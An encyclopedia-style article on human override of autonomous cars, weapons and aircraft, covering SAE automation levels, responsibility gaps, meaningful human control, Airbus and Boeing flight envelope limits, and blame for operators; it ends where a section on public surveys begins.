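# Human override of autonomous machines

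## What it means to override an autonomous machine

Human override occurs when a person replaces or cancels a decision that an autonomous machine has made or is carrying out. The machine may be a car, an aircraft, a weapon or a program that handles insurance claims. People loosely call a machine autonomous when it can act for some time without anyone directing each step. Override is one kind of intervention, a broader term for any human action that changes what the machine does, from a hint sent by radio to a full takeover of the controls. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have written about who should hold the power to override, mostly in cars and weapons, but they use different terms.

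Suppose a driverless taxi stops for a large object in its lane, which is actually an empty bag. The passenger is late and wants to keep going. A remote assistant, watching through the car's cameras, sees that the object is only a bag. A police officer wants the lane cleared for an ambulance, whatever the object is. The company that runs the fleet wants its own rules followed, whatever the other three think. The stop, the bag and the remote assistant come from an example in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering standards body SAE International defined most of the terms for automated driving. The officer's situation is also realistic. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator told developers in July 2026 that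 it saw "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of first responders, including ambulances.

Each of these people can influence the car at a different point. The passenger may only have a stop control, which is no use once the car has stopped. The assistant can correct the software's identification of the object. The officer can shout or wave, which gives the sensors something to detect, but the software may not recognise the signal, and SAE's terminology does not count it as driving the car. The company had its influence long before, when it chose the streets, the hours and how cautious its cars should be near objects they cannot identify.

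### Forms of intervention

Interventions differ in timing and depth. The earliest is approval before the machine acts. For example, a warehouse program proposes to reorder some goods, and a clerk must agree before the order goes out. Only the clerk's refusal would be an override, because agreeing cancels nothing. A person can also approve a whole class of actions at once by setting limits, as the taxi company did.

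Once the machine is acting, a person can correct one of its goals or perceptions and leave the rest alone. The remote assistant who identifies the bag does this, as does one who sketches a new path around a building site, and in both cases the car still does all the driving. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives a low-tech example in which a driver sees that her self-parking car will roll over the bare soil around a tree, and stands in the way so that the sensors make it turn sooner.

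A person can also pause the machine, as Herrmann's driver might while a group of small children walks past, and let it resume afterwards. He separates this from the emergency stop, which ends the whole process and may require an awkward restart. He argues that people avoid pressing a button like that and let a doubtful process run on instead. A takeover is a deeper intervention, in which a person in or near the machine assumes direct manual control, as when the driver gets in and parks the car herself. Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they demand, with the pause lowest. He based the ranking on a psychological theory of action and did not test it on users.

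The last form of override is reversing a decision afterwards. An official can clear someone whom a program wrongly flagged for suspected benefit fraud, or an insurer can pay a claim that its software refused.

Approval, correction, stopping and takeover cannot prevent harm that has already happened, though stopping the machine may keep the harm from growing. The remaining option is reversal, which works only where someone can undo the effect. Nobody can reverse a collision or a missile strike, so an override of a car or weapon has to come before the harm, and on the road that often means within seconds.

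### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons classify machines by where a person stands in relation to the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, which they call the loop. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, gives the usual definitions. A person is in the loop when they take a direct part in the machine's decision, as when a weapon fires only after an operator presses the release. A person is on the loop when the machine can complete the task alone but the person can override it throughout. An example is a test driver, who is trained to sit in the driver's seat of a test vehicle and take over when needed. People are out of the loop, or off it, when nobody can guide or override the machine after its release. Wood's everyday example is an office thermostat that its owner can set only early in the morning. If a colleague who must keep warm visits later that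 day, nobody can change the setting.

The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy, which the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition covers weapons with nobody in or on the loop, as well as weapons that don't need further intervention but still allow it.

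The loop terms can easily suggest more oversight than there is. Wood points out that an operator who must press a button may know too little about the machine or the situation for the press to mean much. Commentators in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, have proposed dropping the loop language for weapons because it falsely implies that somebody is watching continuously. Wood also argues that limits set in advance can give people real control over a machine they can no longer recall. This claim is part of the dispute over meaningful human control, the requirement that a machine's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to responsible people.

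### The vocabulary of driving

Road vehicles have a more precise set of terms. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. It includes steering around a double-parked van but not choosing a destination, so a passenger who changes the destination halfway has not overridden the driving. SAE International sorts driving features into levels 0 to 5 according to how much of this task the system does and who steps in when it can't go on. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for override.

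At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises and corrects it. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* names BMW, Ford and Tesla among the makers that sell this kind of driver assistance. The rule of thumb in *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, is that anyone who still has to pay attention is still driving.

At Level 3 and above, an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does the whole driving task without a supervising driver, at least in some conditions. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away but must respond to an alert or an obvious breakdown. In SAE's example, a traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene on a freeway and issues a request to intervene, and the person takes the wheel and drives around the wreck. That response is called the fallback, and it is needed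 when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions its maker designed it for. According to Kommersant, Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021.

At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback. In SAE's example of a city-centre vehicle, the system responds to a fault by switching on the hazard lights, moving to the shoulder, parking and summoning help. The vehicle is then in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example of Level 4, and Božović (2026) uses them as one in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

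SAE's definition of "minimal risk" is less safe than the term suggests. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, a vehicle may stop on the shoulder or in its lane of travel, so a car that stops in a live lane with an ambulance behind it may still meet the definition. A commentator at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) described the term as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and found it ambiguous.

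A Level 4 vehicle may still get help from a human. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of the SAE committee described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If someone in the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, that person is a remote driver and the car is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the pass itself, the person is a remote assistant and the car is Level 4. The levels describe intended roles and give little information about performance, so someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still supposed to respond. The manufacturer assigns the level, and by SAE's own account no set of tests could establish it. In the September 2026 edition, SAE International (2026) reworded its short descriptions to make the human's role clearer (Level 4 now reads "human driving not needed to mitigate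 risk") and stated that the document is not a safety standard.

A person's power to override a vehicle shrinks as its SAE automation level rises. Systems at Levels 2 and 3 switch off as soon as the person asks. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, for instance in a tight curve, or until it has left a high-speed convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage. In a vehicle without a steering wheel, the passenger may only be able to demand a stop. SAE allows designers to bar passengers from performing the fallback to reduce the risk of a crash, which implies that human intervention can itself cause harm.

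### Two ways for an override to fail

An override can fail because nobody attempts one, leaving a bad decision in place. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash on an expressway in Jiangxi Province in October 2025. The car was in driver-assistance mode, and the driver had taken both hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The system did not detect a broken-down trailer in the lane, and the collision killed a family of three. Investigators mainly blamed the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system. Remote staff can also miss errors because nobody alerts them. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman says the safety problem is a vehicle that should call for assistance but does not, because its software has not detected that anything is wrong.

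The other failure is overriding a decision that was right. In a convoy, the system may be holding a gap that no human could hold, and a nervous passenger who grabs the wheel creates the danger. Herrmann describes a less clear case. Emergency braking assistants in trucks sometimes brake when a car merges closely in front, so some drivers switch the assistant off near motorway entrances and sometimes forget to switch it back on. The first override may have been sensible, but it then cancels the assistant's decisions for the rest of the trip, including any that would have prevented a rear-end crash. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it comes back on and signals the driver.

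### When overriding does more good than harm

Whether giving a person override power improves outcomes depends on how often each kind of failure occurs. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that the person corrects in time. Let *f* be the share of the machine's right decisions that the person overrides, and *b* the share of those overrides that do harm. Assume for now that all errors are equally serious.

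With nobody overriding, the rate of harmful outcomes is simply *e*. With a person, the uncaught errors remain, *e*(1 − *d*), and the harmful corrections of good decisions come on top, (1 − *e*)·*f*·*b*. The person helps if this sum is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to:

*e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*·*b*

The left side is the harm the person prevents and the right side the harm the person adds. The following numbers are invented, to show how the rule behaves. Say the person catches 80% of errors (*d* = 0.8), needlessly overrides one good decision in a thousand (*f* = 0.001), and does harm in 5% of those cases (*b* = 0.05). Per million decisions, rounded:

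| | Machine errs once in 10,000 | Machine errs once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with nobody overriding | 100 | 10 |
| Errors the person catches | 80 | 8 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 2 |
| Harm from needless overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful outcomes with the person | 70 | 52 |

With the worse machine, the person reduces harmful outcomes from 100 to 70. With the better one, the same person, just as alert, raises them from 10 to 52. The person prevents as much harm as they cause when the machine makes about one error in 16,000 decisions. As the machine improves, there are fewer errors left to catch, but the harm from needless overrides barely changes because nearly all of the machine's decisions were already good. To reduce harm with the better machine, this person would have to override needlessly fewer than 16 times in 100,000 good decisions, instead of 100.

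Asking for more vigilance does not automatically help, because a warier person usually catches more errors but also interrupts more good decisions. With the worse machine, raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.9 prevents ten harmful outcomes per million, which is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than 200 extra needless overrides.

An average over all decisions also hides where a person is most useful. When the taxi stops for a bag and asks for help, its own decision is unusually likely to be wrong. That makes *e* high and an override probably worthwhile, even if the same person would do harm by second-guessing every turn. Real numbers for the rule are hard to get because once someone overrides the machine, nobody sees what it would have done. Estimates of *f* and *b* therefore always rest on a reconstruction.

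If the two kinds of error do unequal damage, the comparison still works once each side is multiplied by the damage its kind of error does. With the better machine, overriding helps again if a machine error does more than about six times the damage of a harmful override. That is plausible where the machine's error is a high-speed crash and the person's is a bumper scraped during a needless stop. In other situations, a harmful override can just as easily do more damage than a machine error.

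The formula does not account for legitimacy. A patient has the right to refuse a treatment even when a program correctly recommends it. Someone could accept every number above and still hold that certain decisions, such as killing in war, belong to people.

The rule also scores each decision separately and ignores its later effects, although overrides can change the machine. Herrmann suggests that if truck drivers suspend the braking assistant at every motorway entrance, that is a reason to reconfigure it for motorway entrances, and that recordings of interventions can serve as training data. He also imagines a plant operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a warning that the current one is about to fail, to find out whether such warnings are reliable. If the warning was right, the formula counts her choice as a needless override and has no term for what she learned.

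## Arguments over who should have the last word

Philosophers became interested in human override through questions about blame. People usually excuse someone who could not have prevented a harm, so they can fairly hold a person to account if that person can stop or correct the machine. If nobody can, either no one is held responsible for the harm or the wrong person is.

### The responsibility gap

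*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A user can learn from the operating manual what a machine will do. When she switches it on, she accepts responsibility for the results, as long as it behaves as the manual describes. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases responsibility depends on control, meaning that the responsible person knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.

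Machines that learn upset this arrangement. A conventional programmer writes every line of a program and can find and fix every mistake. Someone who trains a neural network, which stores what it learns as numerical weights spread over many connections, can't inspect what it has learned and can only test its behaviour. If the machine keeps learning by trial and error after delivery, the tests go out of date too, and some errors become unavoidable. Matthias imagined a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings in use, and nobody in the building gave a command that caused it. Matthias concluded that blaming any of these people would be unjust, and he called the result a responsibility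 gap. He did not expect societies to give such machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

Matthias thought it impossible for a supervisor with an override to control two kinds of machine. Some have better information than their supervisor, as a navigation computer does. Others work too fast or handle too many variables at once, like the computer that controls a nuclear power plant. He also discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist, and remarked that nobody would need the program if an expert could check every diagnosis.

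Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued against autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced software that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would be too great a burden. He held that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, which is the least that an army owes its enemies and their families. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous weapon can by its nature make choices they did not predict. The commander took a risk by sending it, much as she would by firing inaccurate artillery, but she does not control the decisions of a weapon that picks its own targets. Punishing the machine would mean nothing unless it could suffer in a way that moved people. Sparrow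 compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be blamed for what they do.

He granted that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he did not expect the rule to last. He thought that air combat would become too fast for a person to decide in time, that enemies would jam the radio links, and that an army that required approval would lose to one that did not. Even a person who keeps the final say may depend on a computer's description of the target. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, names two military systems that recommend targets, Lavender and Maven.

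### Replies to the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts responses to the responsibility gap into fatalists, who think nobody can close it, deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb it, and a constructive group in between. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes a hard deflationist line, calling the gap a mirage because a machine that can bear no responsibility cannot take any away from people. It holds designers responsible for the system's architecture, deployers for the setting they put it in, and operators for checking its output. This doesn't answer Matthias, who worried that none of these people had enough control over the machine to deserve responsibility for what it did. Assigning responsibility by role doesn't show that they had that control.

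A better reply distinguishes a particular failure from the general risk of failure. The manufacturer cannot foresee that this executive will miss this meeting, but it knows that lifts which learn by trial and error will sometimes strand people, and it fully controls the decision to sell them. Matthias conceded in a footnote that a maker who failed to advertise the danger might be responsible for the sale. He rejected statistical knowledge as an answer because a good average guarantees nothing about one lift. But responsibility rarely depends on guarantees. A drug company that knows one patient in ten thousand will react badly is responsible for putting the drug on the market, even though it cannot say which patient that will be.

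Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what a weapon does. Sparrow would answer that the commander then takes the blame for an atrocity when she chose only a risk. That objection is strong in war, where a criminal conviction usually requires knowledge and intention, but much weaker for lifts and taxis, where the practical questions are who pays and who must fix the fault.

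Other writers would create a new party to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes ways for the state and third parties to hold an AI system itself accountable, or its owner where they can find one. In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias later proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that would leave aside whether machines have minds. Such schemes could give victims someone to claim against, though they would not meet Sparrow's demand for meaningful punishment. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias shifted his emphasis, saying that closing the gap meant taking on companies such as Google and Apple.

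The argument that a commander accepted the risk works only if she understood it at the time. If she had never learned what her weapon mistakes for a tank, she did not accept that danger in any serious sense.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", and many governments endorsed it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, philosophers of free will who had asked when people are responsible for their everyday actions, given that every action has earlier causes.

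Fischer and Ravizza argued that a person needs "guidance control" to be morally responsible for an action, and that this has two conditions. First, the process behind her action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a fair range of situations it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and to act on it. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble outside and knows he should help, but cannot leave the house, fails this condition. Second, the process must be her own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she can't blame the coin afterwards. Someone acting under brainwashing fails this condition, however sensibly he responds to reasons.

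Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turned each condition into a requirement on the whole arrangement of people, software and surroundings. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts those reasons depend on. The system must get the right result, and it must also be true that it would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. They took this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrated it with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly because it had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that spared children only because none had yet appeared near its targets would fail the same test.

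The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame her for what it does. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will use it carefully, while the commanders accept that they are responsible but overrate the weapon. The condition fails because no one person has both kinds of understanding, even though the organisation as a whole does.

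Tracing also allows responsibility to begin well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly at the moment of the crash, but he was able to when he decided to drink. The two philosophers extend this to pilots and collision-avoidance systems, which steer aircraft apart when they come dangerously close. A pilot should check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and designers should make that check possible. If he could not have discovered that the system would stop him, responsibility traces back to the designers.

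Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. To gain a military advantage, a commander might knowingly send a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. She would have meaningful control over it and would therefore be culpable.

### A working brake without control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, applied the theory to dual-mode cars, which a person can drive or hand over to software. Traffic psychologists already had John Michon's notion of control, which has three levels: planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the wheel and pedals. On an undemanding reading, a driver controls the car as long as it responds to her at any of these levels, so she can easily count as in control while having very little influence over it.

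In 2016 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot on drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so he was supposed to supervise it. He could have overridden it by touching the wheel or the pedals, and braking in time would have prevented the crash. If control means having a working override, he was in control until the collision.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons by how far they are from the movement they explain. They call wanting to brake now a proximal reason. Wanting to get home alive is more distal, since it is more general and usually further from the act in time. The Tesla was built to respond reliably to its driver's proximal reasons, but it could not detect that they conflicted with a distal one. By leaving the wheel and pedals alone for a long time, he had in effect given up the moment-by-moment driving, but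 he still meant to reach his destination. The sensors missed the lorry. The software also could not detect that he was unable to step in, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane after he failed to respond to its warnings.

The tracing condition was also doubtful. The driver may have had no training for this kind of supervision, and the name "Autopilot" may have led him to overestimate what the car could do. A manufacturer may understand the limits of both its system and its customers, and still pass responsibility to those customers through terms and conditions. Tesla argued that the car had behaved within its stated limits and had warned the driver several times. Those warnings count against him, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude only that he may not have been fully responsible. But his ability to override the car protected him only if he was watching, and the design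 did little to ensure that he was.

### Control without an override

Two invented drivers illustrate the reverse case. Lucy dislikes automation and drives home by hand in thick fog. Her car cuts the engine and swerves around a wreck she has not seen. She loses control of the steering for those seconds, but the maneuver serves her goal of getting home safely. John, on the same road, is using the automated mode. He notices the wreck but would rather not stop. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the wheel goes loose and the pedals stop working. The car then parks, tells him to get out and help, and places an emergency call.

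John has no override, but by this theory his car may be under meaningful human control, because it responds to a legal duty of rescue, which lawmakers adopted for everyone's benefit. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control. Changing the road can also increase it. For example, a city could give automated vehicles their own lanes, so that a vehicle that handles cyclists badly would never meet one.

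One proposal holds that a commander keeps control of an autonomous weapon, even if nobody approves each strike, as long as she follows established targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this in principle, much as Wood does for limits set in advance, but doubt that it works in practice. The commander would have to judge how the software copes with the particular battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could switch it off in time. She may be unable to judge these things even if the procedures require it.

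Many people will still find it odd to call John's car "under human control" when the only human in it has just lost control. The theory is consistent on this point, but the phrase doesn't specify whose control. The car could follow the reasons of a legislature, a manufacturer or a driver, and John's complaint is about which of them it obeys.

### Whose reasons the machine should follow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their tracking condition, which requires a machine to respond to human reasons, does not specify whose reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed that a car should follow the most proximal reason, meaning the one closest to the immediate action, that does not conflict with a more distal one. Traffic law therefore takes priority over the driver's plans, and her plans take priority over a careless turn of the wheel. A different rule could favour the driver's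 freedom, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave the choice to public debate.

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that machines should track normative reasons, which are facts that actually count in favour of an act, rather than motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act. A woman who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to carry an umbrella but no normative one. Designers had been writing as though machines should track motives and intentions, but the philosophy of responsibility that gives the theory its appeal concerns good reasons. A drug addict who acts on an irresistible craving is motivated, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons he has to stop.

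Fixing that creates another problem, because some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that good reasons are the same for everybody. If so, the driver and the designer have the same good reasons, and knowing which reasons a car follows will not show who is responsible for it. Veluwenkamp describes three solutions and prefers to drop the idea that tracking identifies the responsible person, using only tracing for that purpose. The theory loses little and arguably becomes clearer, because tracking then covers the machine's conduct and tracing covers who answers for it. This solution does not settle who decides when people disagree about what the good reasons are.

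Kozlovski considers a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, so a car that responded only to good reasons would refuse. It would then be supervising its owner's life as well as his driving. Designers could avoid this by listing in advance the decisions the car cannot override, such as the choice of destination.

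Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons sometimes don't determine an answer. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the matter, and it usually doesn't. In his harder example, an officer deciding how to treat soldiers who mutinied over unpaid wages must weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could assign each consideration a weight and compute a result, but he thinks the weights would be fictitious because the considerations have no common unit. The scale of proximal and distal reasons has the same problem if designers read it as a set of numbers. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scoring method for automated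 driving that rates how far each person connected with the system can exert control. Such scores may help engineers compare designs, but Kozlovski's objection is a reason for caution about adding up unlike things.

The objection matters less on the road than in a court martial, since the reasons for and against hitting a lorry are not finely balanced. When the reasons don't settle a choice, that seems to support letting a human override the machine. Ruth Chang, a philosopher whose work Kozlovski discusses, holds that a person facing such a choice can create a reason for one option by committing herself to it. If she is right, a human can contribute something to these choices that more computing power would not. Kozlovski leaves open whether a machine could use a similar method.

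### Four claims to the override

Even with a perfect account of what counts as a good reason to override a machine, several people would each think their own reason should prevail. Suppose a woman owns a driverless car and lets a ride company run it in its fleet. The car is carrying a passenger when it stops in front of a hydrant on a street where a shop is burning. The fire officer wants it moved at once, over the kerb if necessary. The frightened passenger wants to reverse out the way they came. The owner, watching on her phone, wants the car away from the heat without damage to its underside. The company wants it to stay put until a remote assistant has checked the cameras, because a crowd has gathered behind it. Each can claim the last word on different grounds.

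**Competence** is a reason to give the last word to whoever is most likely to be right, which depends on the question. The officer knows how the fire may spread and where the hoses must go. The remote assistant can see behind the car, which the officer cannot. The passenger may know that he has asthma, and the owner knows almost nothing that the others don't. The software may be better than all four at some tasks, such as steering around the crowd. Competence is a poor basis for settling a dispute on the spot, because nobody can check credentials in ten seconds. It also doesn't guarantee good aims, since a company whose cars drive very well may still care too much about its repair bills.

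The passenger's life is at stake, which gives him a claim that doesn't depend on his being right. That claim supports leaving the car more clearly than steering it, because walking away risks only himself, while reversing into the crowd risks other people's lives, and they have no controls to press. It entitles him to a stop control and an exit. It would justify driving only if staying or walking would probably kill him and the car could move without endangering anyone else.

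The company will argue that it should have the last word because it pays if the car hits someone. It would indeed be unfair to make a company answer for a manoeuvre it was powerless to prevent. But the principle behind Matthias's gap is that responsibility requires control, and the reverse, that whoever is responsible should have control, gives strange results. An insurer may end up paying for the crash, and nobody thinks that the insurer should steer. A company could also buy authority over a fire scene simply by promising to cover the damage. The principle works better as a limit on blame, so that a passenger who had only a stop button doesn't have to answer for the route. The owner's claim is weaker than the company's, because most of what she stands to lose is money.

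The officer relies on **public authority**. She acts for people who are not in the conversation, including anyone upstairs in the burning building, and she answers to a superior and the law for her actions. Her claim holds even if she knows little about cars, because someone has to coordinate the street. John's car similarly puts a duty to strangers ahead of the driver's plans. The officer's authority covers the emergency but not where the passenger goes for dinner, and it does not extend to someone who only looks like an emergency worker. It also supports her order to clear the hydrant more strongly than her choice of path. If a child is standing behind the car where the officer cannot see her, software that brakes despite the order to reverse does what the officer would want.

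Dividing the decision resolves most of the dispute. The officer decides that the car must move, the assistant or the software finds a path, and the passenger decides whether to stay inside. The company and the officer may still disagree if the company thinks moving is too dangerous and the officer insists. She should prevail unless she hasn't noticed the danger, because she has to weigh the company's interest along with others, and her decision is the one open to public challenge. Her authority has little practical effect unless the car provides some way for her to use it.

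### Machines that may refuse

If competence counts at all, a machine may sometimes have the better claim to the last word. Many designers of automated aircraft instead held that the human must always keep final authority. The engineers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012), used probability theory to argue that a machine should be able to take control without an order in some urgent situations. Inagaki had earlier made a similar case about take-off. If an engine fails just before the aircraft reaches the speed at which it can no longer stop on the runway, the crew may have no time to hear a warning, judge it and act. He proposed letting the computer decide in that short interval and leaving the decision to the crew the rest of the time.

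A simplified version of the reasoning, with invented numbers, runs as follows. A car's sensors report an obstacle, and the driver has not braked. Either she has judged correctly that the road is clear or she has missed something. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given the alarm and her behaviour. Let *L* be the damage from a crash that braking would prevent, and *l* the damage from braking for nothing. If she is not going to brake in time, the car should do so when:

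*p* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *l*

If a crash is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of real danger is above about 2%. Suppose that half of all alarms are real, and that drivers fail to brake for 5% of real dangers and 90% of false alarms. A driver's failure to brake is then strong evidence that the road is clear, but it lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 5%, which is still high enough that the car should brake.

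The result changes if she is pressing the accelerator hard. If drivers do this in 0.5% of real dangers and 50% of false alarms, *p* is about 1%, and the car should leave the decision to her. Acting for a driver who has done nothing is therefore easier to justify than overriding one who has given a clear command. The calculation also leaves out what people learn from needless braking, such as truck drivers' habit of switching the assistant off, which Herrmann describes.

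Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about whether an aircraft's computers should be able to override a pilot's clear command. On Airbus airliners since the A320 of 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends requests to computers that, in normal operation, prevent the aircraft from banking too steeply, stalling or exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing built softer limits into its 777, which entered service in 1995. The control column becomes harder to move as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. Boeing's stated principle was that the pilot has final authority.

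Supporters of Boeing's approach cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling roughly five times the force of gravity, which damaged the tail, and they landed safely. A hard limit at half that force might have caused the aircraft to crash into the sea. Supporters of Airbus answer that its protections might have prevented the fall, and that a pilot trying to avoid a mountainside can pull the stick fully back at once without fear of stalling. When an A320 ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, US investigators found that the protection had let the captain pull fully back without stalling, but had also held the nose a little lower than he commanded.

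The two philosophies differ less in practice than summaries suggest. When Airbus computers lose reliable data, some of the hard limits switch off and the pilot gets more freedom. This makes sense if authority should go to whichever of pilot and computer is more competent, but it changes the rules when the pilot is already dealing with a failure. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, and the stall protection switched off. One of the pilots kept pulling the stick back, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading, which contributed to two crashes. Accidents in which a limit was decisive are too rare to show which policy is safer overall.

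More recent design advice leans towards Boeing's side. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents fourteen rules drawn from 120 articles and revised with feedback from 21 practitioners. The rules include making the technology only as assertive as it needs to be and having it defer to people. This process shows that designers find the rules usable, but it did not measure whether deferential machines cause less harm.

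Whichever policy a manufacturer picks, a limit that pilots cannot override should take responsibility away from them along with authority. If the computer blocks a manoeuvre that would have saved the aircraft, the pilot should not take the blame, and someone who set the limit should be ready to answer for it.

### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame often stays with the operator when authority has gone elsewhere. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely influence, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of her cases, the operators drew much of the criticism, although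 their panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had stuck open. She also discusses Flight 447, where attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

The idea resembles Sparrow's warning about commanders, but Elish was describing what already happens to people at work. It also explains why adding a person to a system can make matters worse, since that person may prevent few errors while making it easier for everyone else to avoid blame. In Kozlovski's hiring example, an executive named Herbert has full authority to choose among applicants. An accredited program recommends rejecting April because of its bias against Black women, but Herbert cannot see the reason. He can override the program but has no reason to think he should, so he signs a rejection he cannot explain.

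One reply is that operators are sometimes at fault, and a catchy phrase could become an excuse for them. Elish's concept concerns misplaced blame, so it doesn't deny this, but it gives little help in telling the cases apart. The tracing condition is more useful here because it focuses on whether the person understood the system and her own role, and whether her training and equipment let her act in time. Kozlovski applies it to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. He says that simply naming the test driver or a software engineer as responsible would not satisfy the condition. The condition doesn't automatically excuse a test driver either, since one with good training, a clear view and several seconds to act might satisfy it.

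In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people perform in that role. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable, which lets agencies adopt them without fixing them. He proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and reject their case.

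Green's argument is strong for officials who receive risk scores, because they often have no independent way to tell whether a score is wrong and may never learn how the case turned out. It applies less directly to a remote assistant who can see that the obstacle in the road is an empty bag. Institutional review can keep a bad system off the street, but it is too slow to move a car that is blocking a hydrant. If the override were dropped because people use it badly, nobody could act when an approved system fails. Green's proposal allows for such overrides, since an agency that could show that its stop button works would be free to rely on it.

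## Surveys on who people want in control and whom they blame

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio left the question of whose reasons an automated car should follow to public debate. Pollsters, mostly in the United States, have asked people the narrower question of whether they would want to be able to take over the car. For about a decade, most people have said yes.

### Keeping the wheel

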